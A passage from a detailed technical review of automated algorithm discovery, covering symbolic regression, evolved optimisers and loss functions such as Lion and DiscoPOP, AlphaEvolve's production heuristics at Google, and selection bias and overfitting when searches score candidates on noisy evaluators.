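*MOSAIC-SR* (2026), which uses a transformer to guide a search, offers the best recent evidence in favour of a trained guide. The paper compares it with PySR and other methods on six older benchmarks. It had the highest rate of exact recovery on all six and was 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast as PySR. Networks that write formulas directly recovered at most 6.7% of the equations on any of the benchmarks. A transformer also did badly on its own in *ERBench*. Together, these results suggest that such networks are more useful inside a search than as a replacement for one.

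The size of the advantage over PySR is less certain. *MOSAIC-SR* recovered nine of the Nguyen equations (75.0%) and PySR recovered one (8.3%), although their predictions were equally accurate. In 2019, Petersen and colleagues found that ordinary genetic programming had a recovery rate of 60.1% on the same equations. PySR's low score may therefore reflect its settings, or how the test chose a single formula from its output, as much as its ability to find the right one. The gap was smaller on 14 equations for systems that change over time, of which *MOSAIC-SR* recovered nine and PySR six.

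### When the guide is wrong

Every guide relies on assumptions about what equations look like, and the guide helps when those assumptions are true. AI Feynman assumes functions have symmetries or separate into parts. It recovered 90% of the harder physics equations but only 67% of a set of rather arbitrary formulas, where such structure is less common. It still did better on those formulas than Eureqa, which recovered 49%.

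In a pretrained transformer, the assumptions come from the software that generates the training equations. *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?* (2025) describes a version of NeSymReS whose training equations had at most six added constants and trees at most six levels deep. A law with eight constants is outside that network's training data. The generator's rules also determine which forms are common in training, and these may differ from the forms that are common in nature.

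Petersen and colleagues argue that a readable result lets them avoid "the need to interpret the network itself". This is true of the formula a search returns, which anyone can test on new measurements.

Testing the final formula does not show whether the network steered the search away from a better one. One of AI Feynman's two failures on the harder equations was the formula for the power of gravitational waves. After simplification, it contains a²(1 + a)/b⁵, which separates into a factor with a and a factor with b. The fifth power made the values vary so widely that the network's predictions failed the separability test. Without the split, trying every formula in order of length would have taken about two years. Udrescu and Tegmark recognized the failure because they knew the answer, but a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know that the search had missed a simpler formula.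 Running most of the search without the network, as LaSR does, reduces this risk.

Measurements also provide a weaker check than the exact rules for cap sets, because several formulas can fit them equally well. The 2025 edition of SRBench included Kepler's data on six planets. According to his third law, a planet's orbital period is proportional to its distance from the sun to the power of 1.5. The closest formula to this law from any of the 25 methods was, in rescaled units,

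1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

where a is the distance. It fits the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00, but tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off, so the formula sets an upper limit on the period. Uranus, which is about twice as far from the sun as Saturn and was unknown to Kepler, takes far longer to complete an orbit than this limit allows.

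## Finding learning algorithms and loss functions as code

Program search can also look for the rules that train neural networks. A loss function measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The optimiser uses the gradient to calculate how far to move each weight. A loss function or an optimiser is usually a few lines of code, and an evaluator can score a new one by training a small network with it. The trained network is still a black box, but people can read the rule that trained it and reuse it on other networks.

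### Starting from empty programs

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang et al., 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms without a language model, starting from empty programs. Each program has three functions: "Setup" prepares the memory, "Predict" turns an input into a prediction, and "Learn" updates the memory once the correct answer is available. The search could build these functions from a set of 65 operations from roughly high-school mathematics, with no derivatives or machine learning concepts. As in other genetic programming, random mutations inserted, removed or changed instructions.

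Good programs are very rare in such a space. Even for data that follow a simple linear formula, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard method. Evolutionary search found them five times as efficiently as random sampling, and its advantage grew on harder problems.

In one experiment, Real and colleagues searched for programs using training data from small neural networks with random weights. They made the search easier by allowing only operations that such networks use. When the data came from a single network, the search found a program with that network's weights written into it. With 100 networks, no single set of weights worked, and the search found a program that learns the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients.

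A less restricted search produced an algorithm that told two kinds of image apart with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear model. The search used images compressed to at most 256 numbers, while the final test used all 3,072, so the algorithm transferred to much larger inputs. It also beat both baselines on three other image collections. However, neither baseline is strong by modern standards, and the search could not produce algorithms that use convolution, an operation that many leading image networks depend on.

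### Lion's update rule

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for an optimiser and started from AdamW, the usual choice for large networks. The starting point mattered because the best of two million random programs was still clearly worse than AdamW. The search again used random mutations rather than a language model. Each candidate trained a tiny image or language model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU, a Google machine-learning chip. The whole search took about 3,000 TPU days.

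The result was Lion, which updates each weight θ in three steps:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here g is the current gradient and m is the momentum, a running average of past gradients. The first line mixes the two into c, with β₁ = 0.9 by default. In the second line, sign(c) is 1 if c is positive and −1 if it is negative, so Lion ignores the size of c. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The term λθ, called weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The third line updates the momentum with β₂ = 0.99, so that it changes slowly.

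Suppose a weight is 0.5, its momentum is 0.02 and its current gradient is −0.3, with η = 0.0001 and λ = 1. Then c = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.012, and its sign is −1. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.0001 × (−1 + 0.5) = 0.50005. The new momentum is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.3) = 0.0168. The current gradient reversed the direction of this step but reduced the momentum only slightly.

AdamW also keeps a running average of squared gradients, which it uses to shorten the steps of weights whose gradients fluctuate. Lion doesn't keep this average, so it stores one number per weight instead of two. This let Chen and colleagues train one image model on 8 chips, where AdamW needed at least 16.

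### From the raw program to Lion

The search produced a raw program of 21 statements, including one that subtracts a variable from itself. Software removed the statements that had no effect on the output, and people simplified the rest into these three lines.

They deleted a hyperbolic cosine because the next step overwrote its result. They also removed an arcsine and a limit on the size of the gradient, after finding that the optimiser worked just as well without them. Three other statements squared a number m, took the square root and divided m by the result. Since m/√(m²) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, a single sign function could replace all three.

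The momentum took more algebra. The raw program updates a stored average v in two steps,

m = 0.1g + 0.9v

v ← −0.109g + 1.109m.

Chen and colleagues rounded the 1.109 to 1.1. Substituting the first line into the second then gives v ← 0.01g + 0.99v, which is Lion's third line. Without the rounding, the factor would be about 0.998 instead of 0.99, and the average would reach back more than five times as far. So people partly designed the published optimiser, based on an idea from the search.

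### How Lion compares with AdamW

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised one model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 75.5% to 77.4%. The gain shrank to 0.65 points when they varied the training images more heavily. An image generator trained with Lion matched the final quality AdamW achieved in 2.3 times fewer steps. Language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text no better when trained with Lion than with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, but they did slightly better on average in tests of specific skills.

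Independent comparisons on language models have been less favourable to Lion. *No Train No Gain* (2023) reports that some training runs broke down numerically when Lion replaced the existing optimiser with no other changes. Zhao, Morwani and Brandfonbrener (2024), in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*, found Adam, Adafactor and Lion about equally good, and suggested choosing between them by memory use and convenience. A simpler rule that takes the sign of ordinary momentum also matched Adam. Chen and colleagues had found that this rule did worse than AdamW on images, so the value of Lion's two averages may depend on the task.

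Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (*Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, 2025) tuned each optimiser separately and trained models with 2.7 billion parameters. Lion needed the least computing time, but the models trained with AdamW did best on the final tests. Wen, Hall and colleagues (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025) found that Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW to reach the same loss on models with up to about half a billion parameters, but the gap grew with model size. They also found that many comparisons use a badly tuned AdamW. In one common setup, changing only the learning rate made AdamW twice as fast.

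The fastest optimisers in the study by Wen and colleagues were hand-designed, such as Muon and SOAP, which multiply gradients by matrices instead of treating each weight separately. The search that found Lion could use over 40 mathematical functions, but matrix multiplication was not among them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this ruled out more advanced optimisers.

### DiscoPOP's loss function

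Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, used a language model to search for loss functions. The losses tune a chatbot on pairs of answers, where a person preferred one answer, y₁, to the other, y₂. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y) the probability before tuning. The quantity

ρ = log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))

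measures how far tuning has moved the model towards the preferred answer. It starts at 0. If tuning doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, ρ is log 4, or about 1.4. The standard method, DPO, minimizes log(1 + exp(−βρ)), which falls steadily as ρ grows.

The search began with several known losses and their scores in the prompt. GPT-4 proposed a new loss as code, and a short test checked that it ran. The evaluator then used the loss to tune a model with seven billion parameters and scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The score went into the next prompt, and the cycle repeated for about 100 losses. The search kept its attempts in a single growing list, without islands or an archive.

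Lu and colleagues named one of the results DiscoPOP. With z = βρ, it is

(1 − σ(z/0.05)) · log(1 + exp(−z)) + σ(z/0.05) · exp(−z),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. For negative ρ, DiscoPOP is close to the DPO loss. For positive ρ, it switches to an exponential. The switch creates a bump in the curve, which these values for β = 0.05 show.

| ρ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
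| −10 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −2.4 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.5 | 0.656 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

The DiscoPOP loss has a dip at ρ ≈ −2.4 and a peak at ρ ≈ 1.5. Training starts at ρ = 0, where the quickest way to reduce the loss is to make ρ negative, which favours the rejected answer. Lu and colleagues call the gradient at this point negative, but their formula gives a positive slope. They suggest that the loss's shape might help by adding randomness or by changing what the model learns first.

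The bump may also explain one of DiscoPOP's failures. In a test where the model was supposed to learn to write positive film reviews, it wrote mostly negative ones after training with β = 0.01. Lu and colleagues suspect that it got stuck in the dip. The formula supports this, because at β = 0.01 the dip and the peak move out to about −12 and 7, so training has to climb much further to escape. The search had used only β = 0.05, and training also collapsed at β = 2.5 and above.

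### Did the new losses do better?

All seven new losses that Lu and colleagues list beat DPO on the score used in the search. The table shows four of them, with their results on two tests that the search did not use.

| Loss | Search score | Wins against GPT-4's answers | Wins against human-preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% | 88.3% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% | 84.7% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% | 88.5% |
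| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% | 87.6% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.2% | 79.8% |

DBAQL had the highest search score but did worse than DPO on both new tests. Against GPT-4, four of the seven new losses did worse than DPO. The search scores were also too close together to separate good losses from bad ones. Another model trained with DPO scored 7.810, so two models with the same loss differed by 0.078, more than the lead over DPO of six of the seven new losses.

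DiscoPOP scored two points higher than DPO in comparisons against GPT-4, a modest lead given that each figure has a standard error of about one point. It did no better than DPO on summaries. Lu and colleagues also singled out DiscoPOP partly for its results on these tests, so the tests are not a fully independent check of its quality. The evidence shows that a language model can write losses about as good as experts' losses, but not that DiscoPOP is clearly better.

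### Evolved optimisers and game-solving algorithms

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another search without a language model, which evolved weighted combinations of a few basic operations. Its best optimiser beat Adam on image tasks and, like Lion, uses the sign of the update. That is some evidence that the sign is useful, but the two searches were not independent, because the developers of the later one knew about Lion and took their basic operations from successful optimisers.

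Lu and colleagues mention earlier work by other researchers, who used genetic algorithms and a specially designed programming language to find readable rules for reinforcement learning.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to two algorithms that learn to play games. One is counterfactual regret minimisation, which plays a game repeatedly and shifts towards moves that would have done better in earlier rounds. The other, PSRO, builds a collection of strategies that respond to one another. AlphaEvolve started from standard versions of both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro revised the code.

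The evaluator ran each version on a set of test games and measured the resulting strategy's exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain against it. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat a player who always chooses rock by always choosing paper, but has no advantage over one who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability. For small games, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly, so the evaluator avoids the noise that made DiscoPOP's scores hard to compare. A good result on small games doesn't guarantee one on large games.

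### Rules inside a neural network

The main alternative to an evolved optimiser is a neural network that learns how to update weights. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on many kinds of small training task. For each group of weights in the model being trained, one network produces the settings of a second, smaller network, which calculates the update for each weight. Unlike Lion's rule, VeLO's can't be written in three lines or checked term by term.

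Metz and colleagues report that VeLO needs no manual tuning and was more than 16 times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on 14% of their tasks. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation, did not confirm the claims about speed and quality. It also notes that the user has to specify the number of training steps in advance.

VeLO took about 4,000 TPU months to train, while the search that found Lion took about 100, though the chips may not be comparable. Lion also takes little compute to run, and Chen and colleagues found it 2–15% faster per step than AdamW and Adafactor. The VeLO and Lion studies used different tasks and baselines, so they don't show which of the two trains better models, but Lion took much less compute to find and is easier to adapt.

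DiscoRL, a 2025 reinforcement learning system from Google DeepMind, also stores its learning rule in a neural network. But a readable rule doesn't always transfer better. PowerSign and AddSign, two earlier optimisers found by automated search, are short formulas, yet both did worse than AdamW when Chen and colleagues tested them on ImageNet.

### From small runs to large ones

A search has to score many candidate programs, so it needs small training runs, but people want to use the results in much larger ones. Some of the tasks Chen and colleagues had in mind for Lion were more than 10,000 times as large as the search tasks. As the search went on, its scores kept rising while results on larger tasks began to fall. Chen and colleagues call this meta-overfitting, and it happened early in half of 50 search runs. They therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times and then 100 times as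 large as those in the search, and dropped programs that fell behind AdamW.

The length of the test run also affects what a search finds. When Real and colleagues allowed ten passes through the training data, all 30 of their searches produced a decreasing learning rate. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 did. A decreasing learning rate is useful in short runs, so the search had adapted the algorithm to the length of the run.

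Short runs can favour the wrong optimiser, too. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), many optimisers beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW narrowed the gap with some of the strongest ones as training continued. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip several times before training ends, and recommended comparing only the final results, which an evaluator can't do if it stops runs early to save money.

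Testing candidates on the real task avoids the problem but limits how many can be tried. Lu and colleagues tuned a full-sized chatbot to test each loss, so they could try only about 100, whereas each run of the Lion search evaluated 20,000 to 30,000 programs on tiny models. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that needs less compute. It learns the numerical parameters of a preference loss on simulated robots, then uses that loss for language models.

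Extrapolating from small runs can also make a good rule look worse than it is. Muon and SOAP were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues predicted from this trend that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that both optimisers consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters, after changes that made SOAP stable with very large batches of data. The two results don't directly conflict, because the prediction assumed much less training data, about 140 billion words and word fragments instead of trillions. But a search that relied on the trend from small models could have discarded both optimisers.

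## Evolved heuristics in production systems

Large computing systems use heuristics to make the same small decisions over and over, such as where to run a job or which data to keep in fast memory. At that scale, even a 1% improvement can be worth a lot of money. Google has put several rules from AlphaEvolve into such systems. Most of the figures for these deployments come from Google, and outsiders can't check them without access to its data centres.

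### Borg's scoring rule

The Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Its task resembles online bin packing, except that each item has two sizes, because a job needs both processor capacity (CPU) and memory. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half its CPU is free, and engineers call the unused CPU "stranded".

Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to rewrite the function that scores each machine for a new job. Let c be the CPU that the job needs divided by the machine's free CPU, and let m be the same fraction for memory. The evolved rule is

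score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg gives priority to the machine with the highest score, although other objectives also affect its choice. The table shows the scores for a job that needs 2 units of CPU and 4 of memory.

| Free CPU, memory | c | m | Score | Left over if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2, 4 |
| 4, 32 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 | 2, 28 |
| 16, 32 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 | 14, 28 |

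The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so machines score better when their free CPU and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. The second machine scores badly because the job would take half its CPU but only an eighth of its memory, which makes stranded memory more likely.

The terms c and m give higher scores to machines with plenty of room, so the third machine scores above the first. Best fit would instead fill the first, which is smaller. But proportion matters more than room. If one fraction is more than about 3.7 times the other, the machine scores below every machine with matching proportions, even one that the job would fill completely.

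In the code, "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual" are the shares of a machine's free CPU and memory that the job would take, although "residual" normally means what is left over. A reader who trusted the names would conclude that the rule prefers machines the job nearly fills, the opposite of what it does. The printed code would also divide by zero for a job that needs no CPU or no memory.

### From the simulator to the whole fleet

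The search started from the rule Borg already used. A simulator of Google's data centres evaluated each candidate by replaying historical snapshots of jobs and machines. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, and Google rolled it out to all its data centres.

Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator, and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. The rule had been in production for over a year when they announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The test on recent workloads and the measurements in real use make this stronger evidence than a simulation alone, but the paper doesn't explain how they estimated what the old rule would have stranded in the same period.

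Borg's design limits the harm a bad rule can do. Borg first finds the machines that are available and able to run the job, and the evolved rule only ranks those. If someone deleted the minus sign, the job in the example would go to the second machine, the worst of the three, and would still run. But a bad ranking repeated across all the data centres could strand a lot of capacity, and large jobs might have to wait for a machine with enough room.

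### Code or a neural network

Google could also have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose the machines. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

The AlphaEvolve paper gives no figures for the claim about performance and doesn't describe the network, so readers can't tell how strong it was. The other advantages come from the rule being a short piece of code. An engineer can calculate the four terms to see which one caused an odd placement, or to predict how the rule will treat an unusual job. Deploying the rule means replacing one function, with no extra software to run a network. A short rule written by a person would have the same advantages, so they are reasons to use code in the scheduler, but not to use AlphaEvolve in particular.

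*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing kind of comparison. It used AlphaEvolve to improve LLVM, a widely used compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. LLVM chooses which function calls to inline, that is, to replace with a copy of the function's code. Copies often make a program larger, but if a program calls a function only once, the compiler can delete the original and the program shrinks. Google was already using a neural network to make these choices when it wanted small programs.

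Chen and colleagues compared the evolved rule and the network with LLVM's hand-written rule. Across more than ten production programs, the evolved rule reduced size by 8.79% on average, and the network reduced it by 8.52%. On versions of a Google search application from four consecutive months, the evolved rule saved between 5.75% and 5.95%, slightly more than the network. As in Borg, a separate check runs before the rule. The compiler confirms that inlining a call is legal, so a bad rule can make a program larger but not incorrect.

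The result is close to a tie, and the comparison isn't entirely fair to the network, which was about two years old and had learned from different code. The evolved rule also had more information, because it could query the compiler about any part of the program, while the network's interface provides 38 predefined features. When Chen and colleagues limited the evolutionary search to those features, its best rule saved only 4.27% on the search application. The network saved much more than that on the later versions, so it may make better use of the same information. But the limited search lacked the automatic tuning of constants that improved the final rule.

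The evolved rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for the hand-written one. But the evolved rule only has to minimize size, and Chen and colleagues warn that a rule for both size and speed might be longer. They also say it is unclear when evolving code is better than training a network.

Improving speed was harder. Starting from a rule that never inlines, a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at 2.4% slower than LLVM's own rule. Gemini 3 Pro started from the same point and failed to beat LLVM's rule in about a week. It beat LLVM's rule, by 0.61%, only when it continued from the best rule Gemini 2.5 Pro had found.

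### Kernels and circuits

AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. Training involves multiplying large matrices, which a chip does in smaller blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. Engineers can search for the best size again whenever the shape changes, or write a heuristic that works for many shapes.

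Novikov and colleagues evolved such a heuristic for a kernel, a low-level program that runs on Google's TPU chips. The evaluator measured the kernel's running time on real chips. The researchers used half of the matrix shapes collected from users to guide the search and the other half to test the result. They report an average speedup of 23% over the experts' heuristic but don't give a separate figure for the held-out shapes. They also report a 1% reduction in Gemini's total training time, which, given the 23% speedup, implies that the kernel accounted for about 5% of that time.

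The heuristic changes how the chip divides up a calculation but not the result, so a bad choice only makes the calculation slower. Google uses it in production. The work took days instead of months according to the paper, but days instead of weeks according to the company's announcement.

Other edits change the calculation and need more checking. AlphaEvolve edited the compiler-generated code for an implementation of FlashAttention, a standard kernel in language models, and made it 32% faster. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. Compilers produce this kind of code for debugging, not for people to edit, so the expert check was probably more work than reading the Borg rule.

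AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices by editing its code in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that later design tools found the same improvement independently. The main benefit was therefore finding it earlier, and the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

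In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying that a circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. They gave no measurements, and it is unclear whether Dean meant the same edit.

### Google's claims of 2026

The May 2026 announcement lists many other gains, mostly without describing how they were measured. One is that AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by "nearly 9%". This appears to be the 8.79% reduction from the inlining study, which was measured against LLVM's hand-written rule. The gain over the network Google was already using was about 0.3 percentage points.

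The logistics company FM Logistic reportedly improved its routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the original routes totalled only about 400 kilometres a day.

The database claim concerns Spanner, which stores data for many Google services. Spanner writes new data to sorted files and later merges them in a process called compaction, which writes old data again. Write amplification is the amount the database writes divided by the amount the user asked it to store. If storing 1 gigabyte causes 10 gigabytes of writing, the write amplification is 10.

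According to the announcement, evolved compaction heuristics reduced Spanner's write amplification by 20%, which in this example would lower it from 10 to 8. *Multi-Queue SSD I/O Modeling & Its Implications for Data Structure Design* (2025) explains that compaction writes extra data so that reads take less work and less space is wasted. A database can therefore reduce write amplification just by compacting less often. Without figures for reads and storage, the 20% doesn't show whether Spanner became more efficient overall.

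The claim about caches has better evidence, but it comes from a simulator. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and when it is full, a replacement policy chooses what to remove. According to the announcement, AlphaEvolve found better policies in two days, where people had needed months. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) seems to describe the same work and does not report that the policies were used in a real chip. The months are an estimate of how long people would need to design a policy for Google's workloads.

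Gupta and colleagues simulated a four-core processor on 11 Google workloads. With the evolved policy, the processor completed 8.2% more instructions per clock cycle than it did when it removed the least recently used data from its cache. With SHiP, the best earlier policy, the gain over that same baseline was 2.9%. The final test used longer runs of the same 11 workloads, not new ones.

SHiP learns which instructions load data worth keeping, but only when the data leaves the cache. The evolved policy's main idea is to learn this at every access, which lets it adapt sooner.

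The search gained less where researchers had already done more work. Mockingjay, a newer policy than SHiP and the starting point for the search, had the best results on a standard benchmark but was 9.5% slower than the simple rule on Google's workloads. Existing policies had clearly not been designed for such workloads. On the standard benchmark, which researchers have studied for years, 18 days of searching improved on Mockingjay by only 0.9%.

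People also had to check that hardware could run the policies, because the language models sometimes wrote policies that exceeded the limit of 48 kilobytes of extra storage, and the simulator can't measure circuit size. Storage is also a poor guide to cost. *CacheFit* (2026) reports that Hawkeye needs the most storage of the policies compared but is the cheapest to build. *CacheFit* therefore includes an estimate of circuit cost in its evaluator, and searching with limits on that cost led to a better version of a neural-network policy. *CACHEFORGE* (2026) argues that a lack of trust has kept advanced AI policies out of hardware, and evolves them as code so that designers can inspect the logic.

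### Evidence from outside Google

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the approach on 11 problems in computer systems using public tools, mainly OpenEvolve. Each search took at most 12 hours and cost no more than $20. They argue that such problems suit automatic search because performance is measurable, the decision-making code is short, and simulators are cheap to run. Checking that a system still works is also usually easy, for example by confirming that a load balancer has assigned every task.

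In one problem, a company wants to run a job cheaply and finish it by a deadline. Cloud providers rent out spare machines at discounts of 60% to 90% but can take them back at any time. The best published rule compares the job's progress with a steady schedule and, when the job falls behind, uses any spare machine available. This can waste time. If setup takes 12 minutes and the provider reclaims the machine after 15, the job advances by only 3 minutes.

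The evolved rule tracks how stable the spare machines have been recently. If they look unreliable and there is enough time before the deadline, it waits. In simulation, it increased cost savings by 7% on average and met every deadline. The final test included the 30% of the data used to guide the search, so the 7% figure may be slightly too high.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, shows how much such results vary. It ran three search systems on ten problems, three times for each setting. On the deadline problem, OpenEvolve with GPT-5 had an average cost score of 112.7, worse than the published rule's 101.7, while GEPA, another search system, did better with 99.1. On a problem about moving data between clouds, all three systems with GPT-5 did worse than the human design, by 10% to 52% on average. On a problem about assigning AI models to graphics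 chips, all three did better than the human design.

The summaries in these papers tend to feature the best results. For a program that balances load between graphics chips, the first study reports a 2x speedup in its summary table and 5x in its text, and the follow-up reports 13x. Search systems are also hard to compare because, as *ROAR* (2026) points out, they record their runs in very different ways. The Berkeley studies support Google's claim that a search can beat expert rules quickly and cheaply, but they also show that a single run can easily produce a worse rule than the existing one.

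### Where other methods remain better

AlphaEvolve's developers often use it to improve neural networks rather than replace them. One network in Novikov and colleagues' May 2026 announcement searches for workable settings for an electricity grid, and AlphaEvolve's changes raised its success rate from 14% to over 88%. Another, DeepConsensus, corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and the changes reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Google published no comparison with a readable rule for either task, so these examples don't show that a rule would fail.

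For some problems, neither a network nor an evolved heuristic makes sense. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* advises against using the product for problems such as linear programming, where existing algorithms find exact solutions and will probably do better.

### Monitoring and rollback

An evolved rule can perform worse when the workload changes, even if its code stays the same. Mockingjay, a human-designed policy, fell from first place to below the simplest rule when Gupta and colleagues tested it on different programs. The Borg rule is tailored to Google's jobs and machines, so Google would need to keep measuring its performance for as long as the rule is in use. The inlining rule held up well without retuning through four months of changes to the search application.

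Novikov and colleagues don't describe a staged rollout of the Borg rule or a procedure for reverting to the old one. Reverting is simple in principle, because both rules take the same inputs and return a score, but engineers can restore an earlier version of a neural network just as easily. Code has a greater advantage when they need to find out what went wrong and fix it. They can correct one term in the Borg formula and test it the same day, whereas a network usually needs more training.

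A circuit can't be replaced once the chip is made, so nearly all the checking has to happen before manufacture. Engineers can partly solve this by leaving some numbers adjustable. Gupta and colleagues identified 13 such numbers in one of their cache policies and tuned them separately for each program in the standard benchmark. This made the simulated processor another 1.5% faster, although they tuned and tested on the same runs. On a real chip, engineers could adjust these numbers to correct a policy that had started to perform badly, but they couldn't change its logic.

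## Overfitting and exploitation of the evaluator

A search keeps whatever scores highest, so it also keeps programs whose scores are too high. If the score contains random noise, the winner may have been lucky. A program can also overfit, doing well on the cases used in the search but badly on others. Or the evaluator may have a flaw that gives a high score to a program that doesn't solve the problem. Retesting the winner on new cases exposes luck, but exposing overfitting takes new kinds of cases. Neither test reveals a flaw in the evaluator, because the same evaluator will score the new cases wrongly too.

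### Lucky winners

Suppose a search produces 10,000 equally good programs, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point. About 95% of the scores are within two points of the true value. But the search returns the program with the highest score, which is on average 3.85 points too high. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates.

| Equally good candidates | Average error in the highest score |
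|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

In a real search, some programs are better than others. If their true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation s, then on average a share s²/(s² + 1) of the winner's apparent lead over the average program is real. With s = 0.5 and 10,000 programs, the winner appears to be 4.31 points better than average but is really 0.86 points better, a fifth of its apparent lead.

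Scoring the winner again on fresh random cases removes the selection bias, because the error in the new score is unrelated to why the program was chosen. This works only if the new scores aren't themselves used to choose a program. If a team retests its best 100 programs and publishes the highest new score, it has selected for luck again. If the programs were equally good, the published score would be 2.51 points too high on average. The same bias builds up more gradually when a team adjusts its search after each disappointing test and then reuses the test, so the team needs a new set of cases for the final measurement.

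Averaging repeated scores also reduces the error, but slowly, because halving the noise takes four times as many evaluations. Scoring all 10,000 programs 100 times each would reduce the winner's average error to 0.39 points and take a million evaluations. Scoring every program once, then scoring the best 100 another 100 times each in a second round, takes only 20,000. If the team uses only the second-round scores, the average error is about 0.25 points. But a good program with an unlucky first score never reaches the second round.

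In an evolutionary loop, a program that scores well by luck influences later programs. If the loop never rescores it, it keeps its place in the archive and keeps appearing in prompts. The search for cap sets avoids this problem because its evaluator returns the exact size of each set. Noisy chatbot grades guided the search for DiscoPOP, and scores are also noisy in any search that tests programs on random samples.

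Luck doesn't explain FunSearch's bin-packing results, even though its searches used random samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran one of these searches ten times and tested the resulting rules on new problems with twice as many items. The rules averaged 0.44% more bins than the theoretical lower bound, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points between runs, compared with 3.90% for the best-fit heuristic.

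### FunSearch's packing rules on other problems

Those ten runs used item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve similar to those found in many real scheduling problems. The bins hold 100 units, most items are around 40, and only about 8% are smaller than 20. The search for the published rule used just five sequences of 5,000 items. On new sequences of 100,000 items, Romera-Paredes and colleagues report an excess of 0.03% for this rule and 3.79% for best fit. As one precaution against overfitting, they had excluded any rule that used the number of bins directly, since such a rule might work only for one length of sequence.

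The new sequences were longer, but their item sizes came from the same distribution. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested the rule on 6,064 problems from 12 other datasets. It compared ten rules: three from FunSearch, two from a similar system called Evolution of Heuristics, and five designed by people. The table shows the excess over the lower bound for best fit and for FunSearch's Weibull rule.

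| Problems | Best fit | FunSearch's Weibull rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, 1,000 items | 4.63% | 3.66% |
| Same distribution, 5,000 items | 4.14% | 0.69% |
| Same distribution, 10,000 items | 4.00% | 0.37% |
| 12 other datasets, average | 5.85% | 113.21% |

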